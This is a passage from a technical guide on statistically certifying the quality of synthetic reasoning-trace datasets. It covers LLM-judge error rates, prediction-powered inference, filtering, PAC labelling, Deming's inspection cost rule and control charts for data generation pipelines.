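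Reusing error rates from a published study or an earlier lot is dangerous, though it saves work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one of Fiedler's comparisons of two models, using one model's calibration for both led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

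Published rates are also measured on unfiltered solutions, whereas the traces in a lot have already passed some verifier. Rerunning the same rules would flag nothing. A different verifier may flag something, but the obvious mistakes are gone, so its miss rate on the remaining defects is probably higher than its published one.

The formula applies to experts too. Suppose an expert misses 10% of defects and wrongly faults 0.5% of correct traces. A lot with 1% wrong then has an apparent error rate of 1.4%, and under the plan of 390 checks it fails 18% of the time instead of 5%. A second expert can remove most of the false alarms by reviewing only the few traces that the first one faulted. The remaining misses raise the chance that a lot with 3% wrong passes from 10% to about 17%. The two sides can allow for this by designing the plan for a rejectable rate of 2.7%, the share of traces that the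 first expert would correctly fault in such a lot.

### The "Noisy but Valid" test

Feng and colleagues designed a test that limits the consumer's risk even when the judge is imperfect. They wrote it to certify that a language model's failure rate is below a limit, but it also applies to a lot made up of traces.

The lab first draws a calibration set, a modest random sample that both the experts and the judge assess. It estimates $m$ as the share of defective traces that the judge passed, and $f$ as the share of correct traces that the judge flagged.

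It then translates the limit into the judge's terms. A lot exactly at the rejectable rate $p_r$ would have an apparent error rate of

$$a_r = p_r(1-m) + (1-p_r)f,$$

or 17.7% with the example's judge and a limit of 3%.

Because this figure rests on estimates, the lab lowers the cutoff by a safety margin. With $N$ judged traces, and $n_1$ defective and $n_0$ correct traces in the calibration set, the cutoff is

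$$c = a_r - z\sqrt{\frac{a_r(1-a_r)}{N} + p_r^2\,\frac{m(1-m)}{n_1} + (1-p_r)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}}.$$

The three terms under the root are the uncertainty from judging a limited number of traces, from estimating the miss rate, and from estimating the false alarm rate. The factor $z$ is 1.28 for a consumer's risk of 10%. Finally, the judge assesses the large sample, and the lot passes if the share the judge flags is below the cutoff.

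Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of passing a lot at or above the limit is at most the agreed risk plus an error that shrinks as the samples grow. They call this a finite-sample guarantee but don't quantify the error, which depends on how many defective traces the calibration set contains. A sample of 390 traces from a lot that is 1% defective would contain about four. They also warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

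The larger problem is the margin. Suppose the lab spends its 390 expert checks on calibration and has the judge assess the whole lot. The first term under the root almost vanishes, but the uncertainty about the false alarm rate remains, and the cutoff falls to about 15.2% on average. The judge would flag 16.2% of the traces even in a lot with no defects. A lot with 1% wrong would pass only if the calibration set happened to overstate the false alarm rate by enough, which would occur roughly 22% of the time. With the same 390 checks, the direct plan passes such a lot 95.5% of the time.

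Direct inspection does better because it counts the defects that the experts find. The new test uses the experts' findings only to assess the judge and doesn't take into account how many of the 390 traces were defective.

Feng and colleagues work out exactly when their test is more likely than direct checking to pass a good lot. For large samples, the condition is

$$(1-m-f)^2 > \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[p_r^2\,\frac{m(1-m)}{p} + (1-p_r)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{1-p}\right].$$

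For a lot with 1% wrong, a limit of 3% and the example's judge, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 15. A judge with no misses would need a false alarm rate below about 1%, and one with no false alarms would need a miss rate below about 10%. None of the judges measured above is close to meeting either condition.

The requirements are much looser when errors are common. If the limit is 25% and the true rate is 15%, a judge with no misses can have a false alarm rate of up to 16%. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, which used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged responses, the test beat direct checking when the judge was good. They found the same on real datasets of toxic comments and unsafe responses. These results support using the method at the failure rates tested, but not for a limit of 3%.

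### Using a judge without trusting its error rates

All of this pessimism applies to methods that need the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need them. An expert checks a random sample from the lot, and the judge assesses both the sample and the rest. The estimate is

$$\hat p = y + \lambda\,(g_{\text{lot}} - g_{\text{sample}}),$$

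where $y$ is the share of the sample that the expert finds defective, $g_{\text{lot}}$ and $g_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares that the judge flags in the lot and in the sample, and $\lambda$ is a weight. If the judge flags more of the sample than of the lot, the sample was probably a little worse than the lot, and the estimate moves down.

A bad judge can't bias this estimate. In a random sample, $g_{\text{sample}}$ equals $g_{\text{lot}}$ on average, so the correction averages zero however often the judge is wrong. But a bad judge can make the estimate noisier, so the weight $\lambda$ matters. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1, while a later version, PPI++, uses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

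Suppose the expert finds 5 defects in 390 traces (1.28%), and the judge flags 70 of the same traces (17.9%) but only 16.7% of the lot. With a weight of 1, the estimate falls to 0.03% because the judge flagged five more traces in the sample than expected. The best weight for this judge is 0.036, which gives an estimate of 1.24%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction. They prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise for large samples, even with a weight of 1. Their variance formulas also show how many expert checks each method needs to match the precision of 390 direct checks. The table assumes a lot with 1% wrong in which the judge has assessed every trace, and adds an imaginary better judge for comparison:

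| Method | Judge with 33.6% misses, 16.2% false alarms | Judge with 10% misses, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert checks alone | 390 | 390 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 21,400 | about 530 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | about 5,500 | about 430 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | about 383 | about 225 |

With the measured judge, the best method saves seven of 390 checks. The optimistic reply to the calibration problem is right about validity, but the saving depends on the judge and, at low error rates, most of all on its false alarm rate. Even with a good judge, there is a theoretical limit on such savings.

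The lab adds a margin of 1.28 standard errors to the estimate and passes the lot if the result is below 3%. This rule is also approximate, so its risks are not known exactly, as they are for the direct plan, and it becomes less reliable when the sample contains only a few defects.

The main condition is that the expert's sample is drawn at random from the lot itself, not from an earlier lot or a public benchmark. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods also assume that the choice of traces does not depend on earlier results. Newer versions relax this assumption, and a lab that wants to stop early, as in a sequential plan, needs one of them. The lab should also choose its judge and write the judge's instructions before the experts begin. If it tries ten judges on the expert sample and keeps the one that gives the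 lowest estimate, that estimate is biased.

### Sampling flagged and passed traces separately

A lab can get the same benefit with simpler arithmetic. The judge divides the lot into flagged and passed traces, experts check a random sample from each part, and the lab weights the two error rates by the sizes of the parts. With the example's judge and 1% wrong, the flagged part is 16.7% of the lot and has 4.0% defects, while the passed part is 83.3% and has 0.4%:

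$$0.167 \times 4.0\% + 0.833 \times 0.4\% \approx 1\%.$$

The estimate uses only expert verdicts, so the judge's error rates don't enter it. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) requires the lab to fix the number of checks in each part before it sees any expert results, and to draw at random within each part. A lab that checked only the flagged traces would learn nothing about the errors the judge missed.

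Dividing the checks in proportion to the size of the parts gives almost the same precision as the best prediction-powered weight. The lab can do better by checking more of the flagged traces, where defects are concentrated. In this example, the best division is about 110 flagged and 178 passed traces, for a total of 288 checks instead of 390.

That division is risky because it assumes the judge caught most of the defects. Each defect found among the 110 flagged traces adds 0.15 points to the lot's estimated error rate, while each one among the 178 passed traces adds 0.47. If the judge missed more defects than the lab assumed, a few unexpected ones among the passed traces will change the result.

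Liu and colleagues saw this problem when they took datasets that people had already labelled, revealed only the labels each method required, and compared the estimates with the results from the full set of labels. The data covered preferences between responses and whether evidence supported an answer, not rare defects. Grouping the items by the judge's score gave most of the available benefit. With ten groups, adding a prediction-powered correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%.

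Uneven sampling sometimes helped more, but it increased the error when the judge was confident about items whose human labels actually varied. Using a first batch of labels to plan the second improved the estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but the nominal 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A certificate depends on intervals that achieve their stated coverage, so Liu and colleagues' advice to start with proportional sampling suits certification well.

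When the judge is excellent, it is even more tempting to check too few of the passed traces. By the variance formula, 65 expert checks would be enough for the hypothetical judge with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, with 50 of them on passed traces. But finding no defects in those 50 rules out only error rates above 4.5%, at 90% confidence. The calculation assumes that the judge's miss rate is low, which the expert checks are supposed to establish.

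About half of this judge's flagged traces would be defective, and those defects would account for 0.9 points of the lot's error rate. To certify that the whole lot is below 3%, the experts would have to show that fewer than about 2.1% of the passed traces are wrong. They would need to check at least 107 passed traces and find no defects, however good the judge is.

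## The cost of checking and the choice between sampling and filtering

An expert check can cost thousands of times as much as a judge's verdict. A lab can run a cheap check on all million traces and discard the ones that fail, which is called filtering, but it can afford expert checks only on a sample. Filtering lowers the error rate by an amount that is hard to predict, so experts then check a sample of the remaining traces to estimate how many errors are left.

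### What one check costs

The price of a judgement depends on how many tokens the judge reads and writes. *JudgeLM* (2023), which trained a family of models as judges, paid about $4,000 for 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, or 4 cents each. Models and prices have changed a lot since then, but cost still limits what researchers do. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what judges need to see, used three commercial judges and stopped using a fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, because of its cost.

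In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) set the cost of labeling the political bias of a news article with GPT-4o at 25% of the cost of an expert label, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 7.5%. The gap is much wider for reasoning traces, because the expert has to solve the problem and read every step.

Schiller's compilation of the Riemann hypothesis archive took 52 hours, about one second per file, which gives a rough idea of the machine time for checking formal proofs. That time doesn't include writing the proof or comparing the formal statement with the original problem.

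The table below estimates the cost of checking the shared example, using round numbers that a lab should replace with its own. The judge reads 10,000 tokens at $1 per million and writes 2,000 at $5 per million. The expert takes half an hour at $100 an hour. Machine times are for a single processor.

| Check | One trace | Sample of 390 | All 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares answers | 1 millisecond | under a second | 17 minutes |
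| Formal proof checker | 1 second | 7 minutes | 12 days |
| Test suite | 5 seconds | 33 minutes | 58 days |
| Judge | 2 cents | $8 | $20,000 |
| Expert | $50 | $19,500 | $50 million |

Having experts check every trace would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 working years. The first four checks take little enough machine time to run on the whole lot, and a lab can divide that time among many processors.

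### Deming's all-or-none rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, known for his work with Japanese manufacturers after 1950, thought that acceptance sampling was usually a waste of money. He argued that a buyer should check either everything or nothing. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule with four quantities. Checking one part costs $k_1$, repairing a finished product that contains a bad part costs $k_2$, finding a replacement part costs $k$, and a share $p$ of the parts is defective. The average cost per part is then

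$$\text{check everything: } k_1 + pk, \qquad \text{check nothing: } p(k_2 + k).$$

The replacement cost appears on both sides and cancels out. Checking everything is cheaper if $p$ is above $k_1/k_2$, and checking nothing is cheaper if it is below.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit at 30 cents each. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so the break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. Each television contained 60 circuits, so the tests cost the company nearly $18 more per television than they saved. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and an undetected mistake cost $500 to correct. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so it was worth checking every transaction.

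Sampling is never the cheapest option under the rule because the rule assumes a stable process with a known error rate. Each part then has the same chance of being bad, whatever the inspector found in the others. If checking one part is worth the money, so is checking the next, and a sample only combines the cheaper policy with the more expensive one. The same conclusion holds for many other inspection plans, even if inspectors make independent mistakes. The conclusion can fail when one result gives information about the remaining parts.

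A lab rarely knows the error rate of a new lot, and its process may not be stable. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming described stability as something manufacturers achieve by removing the causes of excess variation one by one. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable.

When the defect rate is unknown, sampling can lower the average cost by helping the lab decide which lots to check in full. Suppose an undetected defect costs 50 times as much as a check, so the break-even rate is 2%. Half of all lots have a 1% defect rate and half have a 3% rate, but the lab doesn't know which are which. Accepting every lot costs as much, on average, as a million checks, and so does checking every trace. If the lab instead uses the 390-trace plan and fully checks only the lots that fail, the average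 cost falls to that of about 786,000 checks, a saving of 21%.

Sampling adds less information when a supplier has a long and nearly perfect record. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, considers a supplier with three bad parts in the last million. Without inspection, the next lot of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 510 parts and finding none bad raises this only to 99.8%. Sampling is more informative for a generator that makes 10,000 errors in a million traces.

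### The cost of a defect in training data

Deming's $k_2$ is the cost of a repair, but nobody can replace a bad trace in a trained model. The closest equivalent is the harm to the model, which a lab can estimate from the training experiments described earlier. Those experiments suggest a loss of 0.07 to 0.20 points for each 1% of the data that is wrong, if the relationship holds at low error rates.

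Suppose a lab would pay $1 million to raise its model's score by one point. If 1% of the lot's million traces are wrong, those 10,000 defects would together cost the lab $70,000 to $200,000, or $7 to $20 each. The $50 expert check costs more than the defect it might find, so no error rate would justify checking every trace this way. (SPC for Excel assumes the opposite for manufacturing, that a defect costs more than a check, or $k_2 > k_1$.) A perfect check at 2 cents would be worth running on the whole lot if more than about 0.1% to 0.3% of the traces were wrong.

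A real judge also discards correct traces, and this changes Deming's calculation. A factory has to replace a bad part whether it finds the fault early or late, but a training set needs replacements only for the traces that the lab throws out. If the judge has a miss rate $m$ and flags a share $a$ of the lot, filtering is worthwhile when

$$p(1-m)k_2 > k_1 + ak.$$

The left side is the harm avoided per trace, and the right side is the cost of judging it and of replacing flagged traces. The judge that Cai and colleagues measured misses 33.6% of defects and rejects 16.2% of correct traces. If 1% of traces are wrong and each defect causes $7 of harm, filtering with this judge pays for itself only if a replacement costs less than about 16 cents. This limit leaves out the cost of checking the replacements.

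A single value of $k_2$ is a rough approximation, because wrong answer keys and defects with a common cause can do more harm than scattered wrong traces. For a company that sells data, the largest cost may be losing the customer. Baudin considers Deming's formula logically sound but points out that damage to reputation, which usually makes up most of $k_2$, is hard to quantify. Deming thought no one could put a dollar value on it.

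### Checking rejected lots in full

Dodge and Romig's practice, called rectifying inspection, is to check every remaining item in a rejected lot and replace the bad ones. According to ASTM, an American standards organisation, this improves the average quality of a series of lots because the repaired lots contain no defects.

Average outgoing quality is the average error rate after this process. If a lot of $N$ traces has an error rate of $p$ and a chance $P_a(p)$ of passing a sample of $n$, and inspectors replace every defect they find, then

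$$\text{AOQ} = p\,P_a(p)\,\frac{N-n}{N}.$$

Only the uninspected part of accepted lots still contains errors. For the plan of 390 checks, which allows seven defects, the results are:

| Error rate before inspection | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate afterwards | 0.50% | 0.96% | 1.15% | 0.96% | 0.30% | 0.05% |

The average error rate after inspection peaks at about 1.15%, the average outgoing quality limit, when roughly 1.5% of the incoming traces are wrong. Above that incoming rate, the average falls because more lots fail inspection and inspectors then repair them completely.

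The limit applies to a long series of lots, not to each lot. If 3% of the items in every incoming lot are wrong, nine in ten lots will be repaired and free of errors, and the rest will still have 3% wrong. A buyer of a single dataset therefore gets either no errors or the full 3%.

Fully inspecting failed lots also changes which plan needs the fewest checks. With the plan of 390, a lot with 1% wrong has a 4.5% chance of failing, and a failure leads to almost a million further checks, so the average is about 45,000 checks per lot. A sample of 1,049 with an acceptance number of 24 gives the same protection against lots with 3% wrong, but lots with 1% wrong fail so rarely that the average falls to about 1,140 checks. Dodge and Romig designed their tables to keep this total low. According to ASTM, each table minimises total inspection, with one set based on the error rate at which a lot should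 nearly always fail and another on the average outgoing quality limit.

The method depends on a full inspection that finds every defect. Having experts inspect a million traces would cost $50 million, which no lab is likely to pay. A lab would probably filter the rejected lot with a judge instead, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### What a filter leaves behind

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automated evaluation, lists the filtering of synthetic data among the established uses of judges. A filter keeps the defects it misses and the correct traces it doesn't falsely reject. With a miss rate $m$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the error rate among the traces it keeps is

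$$p' = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

For the judge with 33.6% misses and 16.2% false alarms, this gives:

| Error rate before filtering | 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate after filtering | 0.4% | 1.2% | 4.3% | 29% |
| Share of traces discarded | 17% | 18% | 21% | 41% |

The filter multiplies the ratio of wrong to right traces by $m/(1-f)$, or 0.40, whatever the ratio was before. When errors are rare, this reduces the error rate by about 60%. When half of the traces are wrong, the error rate falls by less than half. The filter can bring a lot down to 1% wrong only if no more than about 2.5% of its traces were wrong at the start.

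The hardest problems therefore still have the highest error rates after filtering. Suppose a lot contains 900,000 traces on easy problems, 5% of them wrong, and 100,000 on hard problems, half of them wrong. After filtering, 4.0% of the whole lot is wrong, but the rate is 2.1% on easy problems and 29% on hard ones. Hard problems account for 7% of the remaining traces but more than half of the remaining errors. These figures assume the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of problem, and it is probably less accurate on the hard ones. A lab that wants the data mainly for its hard problems should sample them separately.

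By the same arithmetic, rectification with a judge is much weaker than rectification with experts. If 3% of the traces in every incoming lot are wrong and the lab filters the lots that fail the plan of 390, the average outgoing error rate is 1.4%, compared with 0.3% if experts inspect every trace in those lots instead. If 10% of the traces are wrong, almost every lot fails, and the average outgoing rate is about 4.3%. The outgoing rate no longer has a low maximum, because lots that start with more errors also have more errors after filtering.

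Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Three judges with these error rates and fully independent mistakes would reduce the share of wrong traces from 10% to about 0.7%, if the lab kept only the traces that all three passed. They would also reject 41% of the correct traces. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The nine gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Human annotators often disagree about these sentences, so mathematics may give different results, but a lab shouldn't pay for nine judges on the assumption that their errors are independent.

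Even a perfect filter has to discard something. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a simple lower bound: to reduce an error rate from $p$ to a target $t$, a filter must remove at least

$$\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

of the data. It reaches this minimum only if everything it removes is wrong. Going from 10% to 4.3% requires discarding at least 6% of the traces, while the example's judge discards 21%. To get from 50% to 1%, any filter would have to discard at least 49%.

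Some newer filters come with a guarantee. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a small random set of answers whose correctness is known. If the model's uncertainty about a new answer is much lower than its uncertainty about the known wrong ones, that is evidence that the new answer is right. A procedure for testing many hypotheses at once then sets the cutoff for keeping answers. On hard mathematics problems with a 5% error target, 4.72% of the answers kept were wrong, compared with 11.32% for another method.

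The guarantee limits the average error rate over repeated use, so a particular filtered set can still exceed the target. The guarantee also requires the calibration answers to come from the same source as the rest. In Kotte's test of a related method, cutoffs set on one dataset failed to meet the target on another in 14 of 16 cases.

A filtered set therefore needs its own expert sample. The formula for $p'$ can't replace that sample, because it depends on the judge's error rates for this particular lot. If the judge missed 60% of the defects instead of 33.6%, a lot with 10% wrong would still have 7.4% wrong after filtering, rather than 4.3%. The plan of 390 would reject either filtered lot nearly every time.

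Experts can also check a random sample before filtering, if the lab has already fixed the filter's settings. The sampled traces that pass the filter are then a random sample of the filtered set. But if 10% of the traces are wrong before filtering, only about 307 of 390 sampled traces would pass, so the experts would have to check around 80 more from the filtered set.

### Repairing only the uncertain traces

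Candès and colleagues offer a cheaper form of rectification in which experts relabel only the items a model is unsure about. They call the results "probably approximately correct" labels because the final dataset has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Unlike average outgoing quality, this guarantee applies to a single dataset.

A model first gives every item a label and an uncertainty score. Experts then label a random sample. For each possible cutoff $u$, the lab uses this sample to calculate an upper confidence bound on $L^u$, the share of all items in the dataset that have a wrong label and an uncertainty of at most $u$. The lab chooses the lowest cutoff at which the bound exceeds $\epsilon$. Experts relabel every item with an uncertainty at or above that cutoff, and the lab keeps the model's labels for the rest.

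Testing thousands of cutoffs doesn't require a correction for multiple tests, because the proof depends on only one of them. Let $u^*$ be the lowest cutoff at which the true value of $L^u$ exceeds $\epsilon$. The final dataset can have too many errors only if the chosen cutoff is above $u^*$. This requires the bound at $u^*$ to be at most $\epsilon$ even though the true value is higher. A valid bound fails in this way with probability at most $\alpha$. Because $L^u$ can only increase as the cutoff rises, any lower cutoff is also safe.

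Candès and colleagues tested the method with a 5% error limit and 95% confidence, repeating each experiment 1,000 times:

| Task | Model's errors without experts | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 14% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18% |
| ImageNet (objects in photographs) | 21.7% | 60% |

GPT-4o labelled the three text datasets, and an older image model labelled the photographs. A fixed uncertainty cutoff sometimes saved more expert labels but did not guarantee a limit on errors. On misinformation, for example, having experts label only the items with an uncertainty of at least 10% saved half of the expert labels but left an error rate of 7.1%. Savings depend heavily on how well the uncertainty scores separate right labels from wrong ones. For political bias, using GPT-4o alone saved 14% of expert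 labels and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, while a trained router that chose between them for each article and rescored the uncertainty saved 42%.

For traces, a model's label could be its final answer, and its uncertainty could be the disagreement among the eight attempts at each problem. Suppose 3% of the million answers are wrong and the lab wants at most 1%. Experts would have to correct at least 20,000 answers, which would cost $1 million even if every answer they checked was wrong. If two thirds of the errors were among the most uncertain tenth of the lot, the experts would have to check about 100,000 answers for $5 million. They would have to check far more if the teacher repeated the same mistake across attempts, because the attempts would then agree on a wrong answer.

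Checking the sample of 390 costs only $19,500, but it doesn't correct the errors in the rest of the lot. PAC labelling is more practical if a slow, expensive model replaces the expert. The guarantee then covers only agreement with that model, and people still have to check a sample to establish how often the model is right.

### A limit on what a judge can save

A judge can't replace most expert checks if it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed for an equally precise estimate, even with unlimited free verdicts.

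The theorem requires yes-or-no verdicts from both the expert and the judge, a simple random sample of items, and an unbiased estimate. The judge must also agree with the expert at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. If 1% of the traces in a lot are wrong, the limit therefore applies to any judge that agrees with the expert on 50% to 99% of the traces.

The reason is easiest to see for a judge that catches every defect. If it makes at least as many mistakes as there are defects, all of those mistakes are false alarms, and at most half of its flags are right. More generally, the largest possible saving is the squared correlation between the verdicts of the judge and the expert. In terms of the judge's error rates and the share $a$ that it flags, this is

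$$\rho^2 = \frac{p(1-p)(1-m-f)^2}{a(1-a)}.$$

The saving from Cai and colleagues' judge rises from about 2% when 1% of the traces are wrong to 14% when 10% are. High agreement with the experts doesn't guarantee a large saving, because a judge that approved every trace would save nothing but still agree with them on 99% of the traces in a lot where 1% are wrong.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. They also showed that a better judge, one that makes a fraction $r$ as many mistakes as the evaluated model, can reduce the number of expert labels by at most a factor of $2/r$. For a lot in which 1% of the traces are wrong, a judge could therefore cut the checks tenfold only if it were wrong on at most 0.2% of the traces.

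This requirement becomes stricter as the data improves. A judge that is right 95% of the time could reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half when 20% of the raw traces are wrong, but not when only 1% of a filtered lot is wrong. The limit may not apply where checking is much easier than solving, as with formal proofs, because the verifier can then be far more accurate than the model that wrote the solution.

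Uneven sampling can also exceed the limit, because the theorem assumes that every trace is equally likely to be checked. The earlier calculation exceeded it by cutting 390 expert checks to 65, but only by assuming that the judge had a low miss rate.

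## Control charts for a data generation pipeline

By the time a lab samples a finished lot and decides whether to accept it, the generator may have made several more lots with the same fault. A control chart plots check results in order of production, so the lab can notice a fault while the generator is still running. In the earlier example, the error rate jumped to 6% on the lot's last day, but the lot would probably still pass. A chart based on 200 expert checks a day would almost certainly have raised an alarm that day.

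Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, considers it somewhat misleading to call acceptance sampling "passive" and process control "active", as quality engineers have done, because a chart doesn't identify the fault and rejected lots are also a warning about the process. A more practical difference is that a buyer can sample a lot without knowing how the producer made it, whereas charting requires access to the process. A lab that buys reasoning data could still ask for the producer's charts. In the early 1980s, Ford required all its suppliers to show that their processes were stable, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*.

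### Ordinary variation and findable causes

Walter Shewhart, the telephone engineer who devised the control chart in 1924, distinguished the variation that a process always has from variation with a specific cause that someone can find and remove.

The number of defects a generator produces rises and falls even if nobody changes anything, because the teacher's attempts differ by chance and each day brings different problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the same version of a model gave a different answer 2.8% to 7.0% of the time when they repeated a question. Someone who edits the prompt after every bad day is reacting to this ordinary variation, and the edits add more of it.

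Findable causes include a changed prompt, a new source of harder or more ambiguous problems, and a broken answer parser (the program that extracts the final answer from a trace). Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the extraction method can move scores on the MATH test by up to 10 points.

A new model version is harder to notice if the lab uses a teacher or judge through another company's service. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies in which commercial models changed substantially, often without notice to users. Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes this test.

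*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026), which applies Shewhart's ideas to model-written software, treats the model, its configuration, its tools and any human interventions as one production process. A lab should therefore record the version of each with every batch. After an alarm, engineers can use these records to narrow down the possible causes.

### A chart for the share of defects

The simplest chart for pass-or-fail results plots the share of defects in each day's sample. The centre line is the average share $\bar p$ from a period when the process seemed stable. With $n$ checks a day, the limits are

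$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}.$$

With 200 expert checks a day and an average defect rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.99 percentage points. The upper limit, three standard errors above the average, is about 5%. Ten or more defects in a day trigger an alarm. The lower limit would be negative, so this chart can't signal an improvement.

If the error rate doubles to 4%, the sample contains ten or more defects on about 28% of days, and the alarm comes after three to four days on average. If the rate stays at 2%, a false alarm comes about once every 134 days. Checking 500 traces a day would catch the doubling on about half of days, but at $50 a check, even 200 checks cost $10,000 a day.

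### Catching smaller shifts sooner

This chart uses each day's data separately, so it doesn't combine the evidence from a week of slightly bad days. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, only 8% of days exceed the limit, and the alarm takes 12 days on average.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. At 2%, an inspector expects four defects in 200 traces, and at 3%, six. The chart therefore adds each day's number of defects $x_t$ to a running total and subtracts five, the midpoint:

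$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 5).$$

On good days the total usually falls, and it never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when it reaches 8. Four days with 7, 6, 8 and 7 defects would bring it to 2, 3, 6 and then 8, although none of those days comes near the daily chart's limit of ten. These are the average times to an alarm:

| Chart | No change (2%) | Rise to 3% | Rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
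| Daily share of defects | 134 days | 12 days | 3.6 days |
| CUSUM | 185 days | 8 days | 3.3 days |

The CUSUM detects the smaller rise sooner and gives fewer false alarms. The difference is greater for measurements that follow a normal distribution. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, a Shewhart chart takes 43.9 measurements on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a CUSUM takes 10.4. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, taking 2.0 measurements to the CUSUM's 2.6, so manufacturers often run both.

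The CUSUM can also start partway to its limit after a repair, so that it signals sooner if the repair didn't work. In the textbook's example, starting halfway cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent. A lab could do this whenever it restarts a generator with a corrected prompt.

A moving-average chart of the type known as EWMA gives recent days more weight than older ones. Each day's value is

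$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1},$$

where $x_t$ is now the day's share of defects and $\lambda$ is often 0.2. Averaging smooths out much of the daily noise, so the upper limit settles at about 3% instead of 5%. In the textbook's comparison, it detects a one-standard-deviation shift as quickly as the CUSUM. It also gives a running estimate of the current error rate, which is easier to explain to a team than a cumulative total.

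### When a machine checks every trace

A verifier that uses little compute can check every trace, which makes the samples much larger. Suppose it checks 100,000 traces per batch and rejects 2% on average. The standard error is then only 0.044 percentage points, which puts the control limits at about 1.87% and 2.13%.

Limits this narrow set off alarms for trivial reasons. If the verifier rejects 1% of traces on easy problems and 6% on hard ones, a batch with 20% hard problems has a rejection rate of 2%, and a batch with 23% has a rate of 2.15%. The second batch is over the limit even though the generator and verifier work as before.

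Real verifiers can be far more sensitive to difficulty. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied judges that assess solutions without a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that these judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Moving 1% of a batch from the easiest quarter to the hardest would raise false alarms by about half a percentage point.

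The formula for the control limits assumes that random sampling is the only source of variation. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* lists as a condition that every item in a sample has the same chance of being defective. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* similarly objects that unrelated programs don't become a uniform production batch just because one model wrote them.

Laney's correction, named after the quality engineer David Laney, widens the limits to match the variation that batches actually show. The lab expresses each batch's distance from the average in standard errors:

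$$z_i = \frac{p_i - \bar p}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/n_i}}.$$

It then averages the absolute differences between successive values of $z$ and divides by 1.128, which turns the average difference into an estimate of the standard deviation, $\sigma_z$. If sampling were the only source of variation, $\sigma_z$ would be about 1. The corrected limits are

$$\bar p \pm 3\,\sigma_z\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n_i}}.$$

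If successive batches typically differ by 0.25 points, $\sigma_z$ is about 5 and the limits widen to roughly 1.3% and 2.7%, which removes most of the pointless alarms. But the correction treats changes in the problem mix as normal, so a real fault of half a point can go undetected.

Separate charts for each type of problem avoid much of this loss. Suppose a parser fault doubles the rejection rate for geometry problems, which make up 5% of each batch, from 2% to 4%. The overall rate rises by 0.1 points, too little to trigger a signal even on the uncorrected chart. A chart of the 5,000 geometry traces alone has an upper limit of 2.6%, so the 4% rate would trigger one.

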